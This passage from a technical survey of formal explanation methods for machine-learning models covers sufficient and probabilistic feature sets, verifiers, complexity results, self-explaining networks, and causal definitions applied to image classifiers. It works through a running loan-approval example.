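One way is to consider only completions close to the original input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, let the other features vary only within a distance $\epsilon$ of their actual values. The guarantee has no exceptions within that distance, but it does not cover inputs farther away, and the analyst has to choose the distance. If we let only one of our applicant's features change at a time, income is sufficient by itself, because the applicant cannot lose both the clean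 history and the guarantor. If we let none change, the empty set is sufficient and explains nothing. The restriction makes more sense for features that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, where even small changes can matter. In an example from home-equity loan data, small changes in either of two features could reverse a positive prediction that a user might think a third feature was enough to guarantee.

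Another way is to tolerate exceptions. A set $S$ is $\delta$-relevant if

$$P\big(f(Z) = f(x) \mid Z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $Z$ is a random input. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) studies this condition for yes-or-no features, and Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, extend it to features and predictions with more than two values. In one of their examples, a decision tree needs two features to guarantee a prediction, but one of them alone preserves it in 15 of 16 completions. A user who accepts $\delta = 0.93$ can have the shorter explanation.

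For our applicant, the probability is the same as the restricted prediction $f_S$, so income alone preserves the approval with probability 3/4. Unlike strict sufficiency, this probability depends on the reference distribution, and it would rise to 0.95 if 90% of applicants had clean histories. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) makes the distribution more realistic by modeling how the features occur together. But, as with conditional filling, features the model does not use can then appear in an explanation. If every permanent job comes with an adequate income, a permanent job and a clean history preserve the approval with probability 1.

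Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, uses the same probability and calls it precision. An anchor is a set of feature values that makes the same prediction highly likely when the other features vary. With a threshold of 0.7, an adequate income would be an anchor for our applicant's approval. However, the lender also refuses some people with adequate incomes, and Izza and colleagues object that an explanation consistent with both an approval and a refusal gives no insight into either. This seems too strong, since an adequate income doubles the chance of approval from 3/8 to 3/4, but they are right that such an explanation doesn't guarantee the outcome for an individual applicant.

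Anchors also estimates precision from samples. If one completion in 1,000 changes the prediction, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of these exceptions about 37% of the time, and the feature set will then look fully sufficient.

Carter and colleagues' sufficient input subsets (2019) are sets of features whose values are enough to produce the same decision when the other features are missing. Bassan and colleagues group them with Anchors as methods that find nearly sufficient sets without a proof. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with no advantages, our applicant needs income and one other feature. If it is an applicant with only an adequate income, a clean history is enough. Other definitions require the model's average output, rather than its decision, to stay close to the original.

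### When another fact breaks sufficiency

Probabilistic sufficiency is not monotone: adding a feature can lower the probability that the prediction stays the same. Our applicant cannot show this, because all three values favour approval. Consider instead an approved applicant with an adequate income, a clean history and no guarantor:

| Features kept | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
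| Adequate income | 3/4 |
| Adequate income, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| Adequate income, no guarantor, clean history | 1 |

With $\delta = 0.7$, income alone is enough. If we add the fact that there is no guarantor, the set is no longer sufficient, because approval then depends entirely on the credit history. This can't happen under strict sufficiency, because every completion already gives the same prediction and adding a fact only removes some of them.

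Without monotonicity, a set may not be minimal even if no single feature can be dropped from it. Suppose a fraud detector accepts a payment if the card and the seller are both domestic or both foreign. A quarter of cards and a quarter of sellers are foreign, independently of each other. For a payment with a foreign card and a foreign seller, keeping both features preserves the acceptance with probability 1. Keeping only one gives 1/4, but keeping neither gives 5/8, because most payments are domestic on both sides. With $\delta = 0.6$, we can't drop either feature alone, but we can drop both. Izza and colleagues call a set locally minimal if no single feature can be dropped. In their experiments, locally minimal sets were usually minimal, so an analyst may accept this risk in exchange for a faster search.

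Monotonicity holds again if we average over all inputs instead of explaining one decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a global version as the probability that another input with the same values on $S$ gets the same prediction, averaged over randomly drawn inputs. They prove that adding a feature never lowers this average. Suppose the lender approves a proportion $p$ of the applicants who share the same values on $S$. Two applicants drawn at random from this group get the same decision with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If a new feature splits the group into parts with different approval rates, the average of this expression over the parts is at least as high as before, because its graph curves upwards. For the lender's rule, adding the guarantor to income raises the average from 13/16 to 7/8, even though it lowers the probability for the applicant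 in the table.

### Many explanations for one prediction

Camburu (2020) points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that explanation methods often assume a prediction has one correct feature-based explanation, when it may have several. The number can grow very quickly. If a lender approves anyone with at least 10 of 20 advantages, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, one for each choice of 10. Because every set has 10 features, all of them are also minimum, and asking for the shortest does not narrow the choice.

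The number of minimal sufficient sets per prediction varies widely across real models. In the 2020 study, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every such set for each prediction in six data sets, using models made of many small decision trees. The average ranged from 1.8 sets per prediction on lending data to 59.2 on German credit data. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that one image of a handwritten digit has 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient sets under a decision tree, some of which have little in common.

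The set a user sees may depend on an arbitrary detail of the algorithm, such as the order in which it removes features. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained predictions for images of digits by removing pixels in order from the top left corner. The remaining pixels were mostly at the bottom of the image, so the explanation was correct but unhelpful. Removing pixels far from the centre first gave a different set for the same prediction, and removing dark pixels first gave another.

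Different models can also give different sets for the same input. Shih and colleagues found 30 minimal sets for a classifier's prediction that a member of the US Congress was a Republican, and the shortest used 9 of the 16 recorded votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks, found sets of three to five votes for the same voting record, and suggested that neural networks may generalise better. But a sufficient set describes only the model it comes from. The shorter sets show that fewer votes were enough to fix the networks' predictions, but they are not evidence that those predictions were more accurate.

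Reporting only one sufficient set can mislead people about a decision. If the lender tells our applicant that income and clean history were enough, the applicant may wrongly conclude that a blemish on the credit history would have led to refusal. The guarantor would have made up for the blemish, as the other sufficient set and the contrastive set $\{x_2, x_3\}$ both show.

An auditor who sees only one sufficient reason for a decision can also be misled. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town, so the decision to admit her has two sufficient reasons: "grades and exam" and "grades and town". Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or home town, could reverse it. They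 prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature. Lisa's admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result were enough. But they also prove that a classifier makes a biased decision about somebody if any sufficient reason for any of its decisions includes a protected feature. An auditor who sees only "grades and exam" will miss this evidence that the college makes biased decisions, while one who sees only "grades and town" may wrongly conclude that Lisa was admitted because of where she comes from.

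The complete reason would prevent both mistakes, but nobody can read one with 482 billion alternatives. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* proposes a summary that labels each feature as necessary, relevant or irrelevant. For our applicant, income is necessary because it appears in every sufficient reason, history and guarantor are relevant because each appears in one, and postcode is irrelevant because it appears in none. This summary is short even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list, but it does not show which features work together or which can replace each other.

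## How can a minimal sufficient set be found and checked?

Our applicant has three features, so we can find the minimal sufficient sets by checking all eight subsets. An image of 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ subsets, far too many to check. Researchers therefore usually look for a single minimal set by deletion, which needs only one check per feature:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature and check whether any completion now changes the prediction.
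3. If one does, fix the feature again and keep it. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Repeat for each of the other features in turn.

Suppose we try income first, then history, then guarantor. The lender would refuse our applicant without an adequate income, so we keep income. If we free the history, the lender still approves because the applicant has a guarantor, so we leave it free. If we then free the guarantor too, the applicant could have neither a good history nor a guarantor and the lender could refuse, so we keep the guarantor and end up with income and guarantor. If we try the guarantor before the history, the same reasoning gives income and history. Whichever of the two we try first drops out, so an analyst who wants a feature to appear in the explanation should try it last.

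One pass is enough because of monotonicity. If we couldn't free a feature while many others were fixed, we can't free it later, when fewer are. This reasoning fails for probabilistic sufficiency. The earlier applicant had a clean history but no guarantor, and income alone was enough at a threshold of 0.7. If we free the history first, the probability of approval falls to 1/2, so we keep it fixed. We can then free the guarantor field but not the income, so deletion returns income and history, one feature more than necessary.

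### Ruling out every exception at once

Each check in the deletion algorithm covers every completion, and hundreds of free pixels have too many completions to run the model on each one. Sometimes a single calculation can cover them all. We can write the lender's rule as a score, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with approval at 3 or more. If we fix the applicant's income and history and free the guarantor, the score lies between 3 and 4, so approval is certain. If we fix only the income, the score lies between 2 and 4, so a refusal is possible.

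A neural-network verifier is a program that can check whether a set of features is sufficient for a network's prediction. The analyst supplies the network, a range for each input and a forbidden output. The verifier either proves that no input within those ranges produces the forbidden output or finds one that does. To check a sufficient set, the analyst gives each fixed feature a single value and each free feature its full range, and treats any change of prediction as the forbidden output.

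Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. They fix the second and third inputs, let the first vary, and calculate the range of each hidden neuron and, from these, the range of each output. The predicted class's score lies between 46 and 55, and the other class's score lies between 15 and 22. These ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient.

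In larger networks, ranges calculated this way are often too wide, because the calculation treats neurons as independent when they actually share inputs and cannot all reach their extremes together. A verifier can get exact answers by splitting the problem into cases. In the most common kind of network, each hidden neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Each case fixes which neurons output zero, which makes the rest of the calculation linear and easy to bound. But $m$ neurons can give up to $2^m$ cases. If the verifier runs out of time, the analyst has to keep the feature being tested, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

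The deletion algorithm makes one such query per feature, and the queries tend to get harder as more features become free. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments, deletion with a verifier took an average of 208 seconds per image for handwritten digits, 31 minutes for small photographs and 6.5 hours for traffic signs. Finding a minimum set can take exponentially many queries.

### Computational difficulty as a definition of interpretability

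These costs depend on the kind of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed using this dependence to define interpretability. They choose a question about predictions, such as whether a sufficient set of at most $k$ features exists. One class of models is then more interpretable than another, with respect to that question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. They use these classes:

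- P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as a small change to the input that reverses the prediction.
- coNP is the same for a "no". A single exception, for example, proves that a set is not sufficient.
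- $\Sigma_2^p$ contains harder problems, in which even checking a proposed answer may mean solving a coNP problem.
- #P contains problems of counting solutions, instead of finding one.

A problem is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers strongly believe, but have not proved, that the later classes are harder than P and that $\Sigma_2^p$ is harder than NP and coNP. Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no features. Their decision diagrams include decision trees, their linear classifiers compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and their multilayer networks are standard neural networks:

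| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features alter the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions does the model approve? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

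The lender's rule shows why minimum sets are easy to find for linear classifiers. Our applicant's score is 4 and the threshold is 3, so the score can drop by one point without changing the decision. Freeing the income could lower the score by two points, and freeing either the history or the guarantor could lower it by one. We fix the features with the largest possible losses first and stop when the features still free can't lower the score by more than one point in total. This gives income and one of the other two.

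In a decision tree, we can check that a set is sufficient by following every branch that agrees with the fixed values and confirming that they all end in the same prediction. Deletion therefore finds a minimal set quickly. A minimum set is harder to find because fixing one feature can change how useful another is, so no simple ranking of features works.

The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, although counting completions is #P-complete for both linear classifiers and networks. A fast algorithm can still approximate the count for linear classifiers, but under standard assumptions none can for networks. One question is easier for trees and another is easier for linear classifiers, so the definition does not rank one above the other. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths, using a finer scale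 of difficulty. If the levels of that scale really differ, finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided the weights do not have too many digits.

Tolerating exceptions does not make the problem easier in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied sets that preserve a prediction with probability at least $\delta$, for models built from logical operations. For any $\delta$ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether such a set of at most $k$ features exists is complete for the class NP$^{\text{PP}}$. The NP part reflects the search through possible sets, and the PP part reflects the difficulty of deciding whether a given set's probability reaches $\delta$.

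Sampling largely solves the second difficulty, because it fails only when the true probability is very close to $\delta$. The search remains hard. Returning all $d$ features gives a set at most $d$ times as large as necessary, and Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha > 0$, unless P = NP. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the exact problem is easier for decision trees, where it is in NP.

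### Easier for every decision than for one

The ranking of models can change when we consider all predictions together. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a set of features as globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input. For the lender, a globally sufficient set can omit postcode but must contain income, history and guarantor, because each of these decides the outcome for some applicant.

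A model can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets for one prediction, but Bassan and colleagues proved that it has only one minimal global set. This set contains exactly the features that can reverse some prediction when changed alone, and every global set must include them. We can leave out all the other features together, because changing them one after another never alters the output. Deleting features one at a time therefore gives the same global set in any order.

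Finding the smallest sufficient set globally, rather than for one prediction, is easier for some models and harder for others. For decision trees, the problem drops from NP-complete to polynomial time. For neural networks, it drops from $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to coNP-complete. For linear classifiers, it rises from polynomial time to coNP-complete, because the ranking by possible loss works only for a particular input. By this measure, linear classifiers are easier to interpret one prediction at a time, while trees and networks are easier to interpret as a whole.

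An explanation can be easy to compute and still be uninformative. For an image classifier, for example, the minimal global set probably contains nearly every pixel, which tells a user almost nothing. It would therefore be odd to conclude that people understand a neural network's overall behaviour better than its individual predictions.

Comparing whole classes of models raises a similar problem. A decision tree with a million branches belongs to an easy class, but nobody can read it. Each applicant also has the same sufficient sets whether we write the lender's rule as a tree, a linear classifier or a neural network, yet the definition ranks the three classes differently. Complexity classes describe how worst-case difficulty grows with model size, so we learn little from them about any particular model.

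Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they note that its conclusions depend on the questions chosen. Their results are more convincing as limits on what explanation methods can guarantee. If finding a minimum set is intractable for neural networks, a fast method for large networks must give up guaranteed sufficiency, guaranteed minimum size, or generality.

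### Faster proofs

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* still requires a set to be sufficient and minimal, though not the smallest possible, and saves time by verifying a smaller network. The researchers merge neurons that behave alike and calculate how much error this could introduce. The smaller network outputs ranges that always include the original network's outputs, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

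A set of features that is sufficient for the original network may not be sufficient for the merged one. In the paper's small example, the third input alone is sufficient for the original network. In the merged network, the two classes' scores range from 17 to 59 and from 4 to 28, so they overlap and the proof fails. The algorithm then takes a possible exception from the merged network and runs it through the original. If it changes the original prediction, the feature being tested must stay in the set. If not, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, splitting one neuron narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which completes the proof.

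This method produces the same set as ordinary deletion, and it reduced the average time by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for small photographs and 56% for traffic signs. A traffic sign still took nearly three hours. The researchers also tested two methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and sufficient input subsets. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its sets were provably sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. The figures for sufficient input subsets were 22%, 0% and 6%.

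Another way to save time is to choose a model that is easier to explain. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Each $f_i$ can be a complicated curve, but the features do not interact, so the reasoning for linear classifiers still applies. For these models, Bassan and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to estimate how far each feature could push the total towards the opposite decision, refining the estimates only until they can rank the features. A minimum set then consists of the top features in the ranking, and the algorithm uses binary search to find how many it needs. For 1,000 features, the search takes about ten queries on the full model.

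They compared this with ordinary deletion, which finds only minimal sets, on three data sets. Deletion tried the features either in their listed order or in an order based on how sensitive the model was to each:

| Data | New method | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
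| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method was slower on the home-equity data, though its sets were much smaller. On the credit data, ordinary deletion with a good ordering produced sets almost as small. The researchers also replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds and gave even smaller sets, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. Verifiers do not yet scale to the largest models.

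### Networks that select their own features

If proofs are too slow, developers can train a network to produce a sufficient set along with each prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, give a network a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice, first as it is and then with the unselected features changed. The training minimises

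$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \xi L_{\text{size}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a different prediction on the second pass, and the third penalises large sets. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance. On the second pass, the researchers can give the unselected features default values, random values, or values from an adversarial attack, which searches nearby inputs for one that changes the prediction. With attacks, they got these results:

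| Images | Share of input selected | Sets that survived an attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12.99% | 90.43% | –1.96% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.46% | 80.88% | –4.7% |

Producing an explanation took less than a thousandth of a second, while Anchors took about two minutes per image on ImageNet. Anchors' sets were sufficient more often there (88.94%), but they covered about 20% of the image. Networks trained on film reviews needed more of the input. With random replacements, they selected about half of each review, and 95.67% of the sets were sufficient.

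Surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof. On handwritten digits, 97.51% of Anchors' sets survived in this study, but the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* confirmed only 25%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different networks. The first may also be too high, because an attack can miss exceptions. The second may be too low, because a verifier that relies on approximate ranges can fail to confirm a sufficient set.

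### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Suppose a developer trains two networks together to explain the lender's decisions. A selector reads the whole form and reveals one field, and a predictor sees only that field and guesses the decision. Although no single field is enough to guarantee approval, the selector can learn to reveal the income field for every approval and the history field for every refusal. The predictor then gets every decision right by using which field it receives, not the value in it. If an applicant with a clean history is refused for inadequate income, the explanation would wrongly cite the history.

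In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) called this "encoding" and found it in popular methods. L2X, for example, revealed a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. A separate predictor that had not learned the code identified only 11.4% from the same pixels, about the rate expected from guessing. They proved that encoding can be the best solution under the usual training objective. If the input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, a selector penalized for each feature it reveals will reveal at most one.

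These methods can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether doctors should rely on a heart scan or a chest X-ray. If the selector reveals the scan when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray otherwise, the predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives. The explanation then omits troponin, even though troponin affects every case.

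Jethani and colleagues address this by training the predictor on random selections, with each feature hidden or revealed by a coin toss. The choice of features then carries no information about the answer, so the predictor has to learn from their values. If it sees only an adequate income, for example, it should learn that the probability of approval is 3/4. They train the selector to work with this predictor, which never adapts to the selector's choices. They call the method REAL-X and use a separately trained predictor of the same kind, EVAL-X, to check explanations from any method.

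On handwritten digits, REAL-X's own predictor was 93.8% accurate, slightly worse than L2X's, but EVAL-X identified 86.7% of the digits from REAL-X's selections. In simulations where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the methods' selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

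The self-explaining networks in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* also learn to select and predict together, so encoding is a possible concern. With random replacements, they selected only 0.65% of each digit image, or about five pixels. So few pixels may be sufficient for the network without containing much visible evidence of the digit.

EVAL-X does not catch every misleading explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a test on film reviews in which the experimenters chose words by their statistical association with a model's predicted label, without examining how the model had used the review. With ten words or word fragments per review, EVAL-X still recovered the label 83.7% of the time, which was high enough for the selections to escape detection. EVAL-X measures whether the selected words predict the label, and a word such as "terrible" can do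 so even if the model based its decision on other words.

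## What does it mean for a feature to have caused a prediction?

We can test whether a word in a film review affected a model's verdict, and didn't just correlate with it, by changing the word and checking whether the verdict changes. Causal definitions, which refine this test, identify causes of the model's output, so a feature that caused a model to approve a loan may have no effect on whether the applicant repays.

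The simplest version is the but-for test, under which a fact caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw clearly caused the bottle to shatter, yet without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

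### The Halpern–Pearl definition

A structural causal model represents such a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and a choice of values for all of them is a context. Endogenous variables take their values from equations. For the bottle, the equations are

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH,$$

where $ST$ and $BT$ record whether Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ whether their rocks hit, and $BS$ whether the bottle shatters. In the context where both throw, Suzy hits, Billy does not, and the bottle shatters.

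Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential definition of an actual cause, a fact that brought about one particular outcome. Halpern modified it in 2015, and Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, restate the modified version. The fact that the variables $X$ have the values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

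- AC1: both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are true.
- AC2: there are other values $x'$ and a set $W$ of other variables such that, if we set $X$ to $x'$ and hold $W$ at its actual values, $\varphi$ is no longer true.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

The set $W$ is called a witness, and holding its variables fixed solves the problem of the backup. If we set $ST$ to 0 and hold $BH$ at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because his rock never hit, and the bottle still shatters without his throw whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

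The lender's rule needs only one equation, $f = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$, and the context sets the three features to 1. If we change the income ($x_1$) to 0, the lender refuses, so income is an actual cause by itself. If we change only the credit history ($x_2$), the lender still approves because of the guarantor ($x_3$). Holding the guarantor at its actual value of 1 as a witness doesn't change this outcome, so history is not an actual cause by itself, and neither is the guarantor. Changing both leads to a refusal, so they are an actual cause together. The approval has two actual causes, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

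Researchers often follow Halpern and also call any part of an actual cause a cause. In that looser sense, all three features caused the approval.

### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to grade causes in 2004. In its current form, we take the actual cause and witness with the fewest variables in total, and the degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{|X| + |W|}.$$

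Income has a degree of $1/(1+0) = 1$. History and guarantor belong only to a cause with two members, so each has a degree of $1/(2+0) = 1/2$. Postcode belongs to no cause and has a degree of 0. If a lender approves anyone with at least 10 of 20 advantages, an applicant with all 20 must lose 11 of them to be refused, so each advantage has a degree of 1/11.

Computing these degrees is intractable in general, but Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, give a fast method for formulas that mention each variable only once, as the lender's rule does. It makes two passes:

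1. Working up from the features, count how many of them must change to reverse each part of the formula. Reversing "history or guarantor" takes two changes. Reversing the whole rule takes one, because losing the income is enough.
2. Working down from the decision, count how many other changes each feature needs before it matters. Income needs none. History needs the guarantor to change as well, and vice versa, so each needs one. A feature that needs $k$ other changes has a degree of $1/(k+1)$.

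This again gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The Shapley values for the same decision were 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, so income gets 5.5 times as much credit as history instead of twice as much. Responsibility depends only on how many changes are needed, not on how common each value is among applicants.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues propose judging other scores by how closely they match responsibility. They trained neural networks to compute random formulas and measured how far each tool's scores were from the exact degrees of responsibility, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. On ten-variable formulas that could include "not" and "exclusive or", the average distance was 0.072 for their own tool, B-ReX, 0.105 for integrated gradients, which uses the slope of the model's output, and 0.269 for Shapley values. However, B-ReX was designed to estimate responsibility and Shapley values were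 not, so the experiment shows that Shapley values differ from responsibility but not which is the better measure of importance.

### Explanations depend on what the listener knows

Halpern distinguishes an explanation from a cause. An explanation is relative to a set of contexts $K$, which we can think of as the situations a listener still considers possible. As Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, restate the definition, $X = x$ explains $\varphi$ relative to $K$ if:

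- in every context in $K$ where $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true, some part of $X = x$ belongs to an actual cause of $\varphi$;
- setting $X$ to $x$ makes $\varphi$ true in every context in $K$;
- no smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions;
- $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in at least one context in $K$.

For our applicant's approval, the explanations change with the listener's knowledge:

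| What the listener knows besides the rule | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$ |
| The history is clean | $\{x_1\}$ |
| The income is adequate | $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ |

The explanations in the first row are the minimal sufficient sets. Kelly and Chockler prove that this is always so when the features are independent and $K$ contains every possible input. The first row also shows that explanations and actual causes can differ. Income and history together explain the approval, but they are not an actual cause of it because changing the income alone is enough to prevent it. History and guarantor together are an actual cause, but they are not an explanation because they aren't sufficient for approval.

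### Image classifiers as causal models

Chockler and colleagues apply these definitions to a photograph by giving each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked (replaced by a fixed value such as black). An output variable is 1 if the classifier still gives the image its original label. They treat everything inside the classifier as a single equation, so the method only needs to run the classifier. They also assume that the pixels are causally independent, which is reasonable for photographs because covering a cat's ear does not alter the pixels that show its eye.

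A single-context explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the original label when all the others are masked. Suppose the completely masked image gets some other label. Then a set of pixels is a single-context explanation exactly when, in that masked image, the masking of those pixels is an actual cause of the original label's absence.

In the loan example, if the masked version of our applicant has no advantages, the single-context explanations are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$. If we start from the real application instead, the actual causes of approval are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The same definition of a cause therefore gives sufficient sets when we start from the masked applicant and contrastive sets when we start from the real one.

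A single-context explanation guarantees much less than a strictly sufficient set, because it covers only one background. Kelly and Chockler took a photograph that a classifier labelled "ladybug" and found a small set of its pixels that received the same label. When they added a few more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt.

Deciding whether a set of pixels is a single-context explanation is coNP-complete, so Chockler and colleagues built a tool, ReX, that finds approximate ones:

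1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier with every combination of them masked.
2. Give each rectangle the score $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be masked before the label depends on this one.
3. Divide the important rectangles again and repeat, stopping when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
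4. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and add up the scores for each pixel.
5. Starting from a masked image, reveal pixels from the highest score down until the original label returns.

The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The resulting set of pixels is always enough to produce the label, but it may include unnecessary ones.

The researchers tested ReX on three classifiers and four sets of photographs. They compared it with seven or eight other tools, depending on the classifier, and applied the last step to every tool's ranking. On photographs from ImageNet, the explanations covered these average shares of the image:

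| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image and Grad-CAM about 4. In another test, the researchers pasted black patches onto photographs without changing the label. For ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

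Other tools did better than ReX in some comparisons. As pixels were revealed to ViT in ranked order, its confidence rose faster with LIME's ranking than with ReX's on all four data sets. On one data set with human outlines of the main object, 62% of the average ReX explanation for ResNet50 fell inside the outline, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM. The comparison of explanation sizes gives ReX an advantage because the other tools were not designed to find small sufficient sets.

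### Several explanations for one image

The label a classifier gives a photograph can have many separate explanations, just as our applicant has two. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, search the map of pixel scores for multiple explanations. In a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", they found three sets of pixels that were each enough for the label. Two included part of the racket, but the third showed part of the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident in the label with that set (0.25 against about 0.23). A tool that stopped after the first explanation could have missed this fault.

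Multiple explanations also undermine the deletion test, a common way of scoring explanation tools. The tester removes pixels, starting with those ranked most important, and scores the ranking higher if confidence falls quickly. Chockler and colleagues describe an image of a starfish with four separate regions, each sufficient for the label. Confidence fell slowly because the remaining regions still supported the label, so a ranking that correctly identified all four got a poor score.

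Sufficiency is only half of what an analyst may want to know. Kelly and Chockler therefore define three types of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the label when everything else is masked.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes the label when everything else is visible.
- A complete explanation is a minimal set that does both.

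With "no advantages" as the mask, income alone is a necessary explanation for our applicant, and so is the combination of history and guarantor. The two sufficient explanations are also complete, because each includes income.

Kelly and Chockler also take account of the classifier's confidence. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A small set of pixels was sufficient for the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete explanation raised the confidence to 0.757, above that of the whole photograph, and masking its pixels changed the label to "toilet seat". Restoring the original confidence required 82% of the image.

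Across three classifiers and three data sets, producing the label with ReX took about 4% of the image on average, and matching the original confidence as well took about 53%. With the rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, matching the confidence took about 54% and 59%, respectively. A tiny set of pixels that is sufficient for the label can therefore leave out most of what determines the classifier's confidence.

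### What causal language adds

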